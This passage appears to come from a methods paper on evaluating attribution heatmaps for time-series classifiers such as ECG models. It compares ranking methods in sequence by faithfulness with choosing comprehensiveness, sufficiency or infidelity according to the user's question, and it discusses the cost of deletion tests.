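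Löffler and colleagues apply their measures in sequence rather than combining them into a weighted score. They first discard methods that fail on faithfulness or weight randomisation, then check the rest for differences between classes and robustness, and look at stability and location last. This avoids arbitrary weights and means that a heatmap's stability or tidiness can't make up for its being unfaithful. Anyone using this approach must still decide which version of the faithfulness test comes first.

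The alternative is to choose the measure that fits the question. An engineer who plans to filter a recording click out of the data needs to know whether the predictions will hold without it, which comprehensiveness measures. A cardiologist who will read only the highlighted two seconds of a recording needs to know whether those seconds are enough to support the prediction, which is measured by sufficiency. A technician worried about small sensor errors needs attributions that predict how those errors will change the classifier's output, and infidelity with small perturbations tests this.

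A measure chosen this way gives a definite answer, but only to that question. It is less useful to someone who publishes a general-purpose attribution method and doesn't know who will use it. The choice also has to be justified, and the justification may remain incomplete, as in the credit example. If researchers choose the measure after seeing the results, they can find a use that justifies ranking almost any method first.

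The two approaches work well together for deletion tests. Researchers can name the main measure and the reason for it before running the benchmark, then publish sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately, since the LeRF and MoRF runs already produce both. With regions of 2.5%, continuing both runs to the end takes 79 classifier evaluations per series instead of 40. Sufficiency figures for small selections need more caution, however, because keeping 10% of a series means replacing the other 90%, which usually increases the distribution shift.
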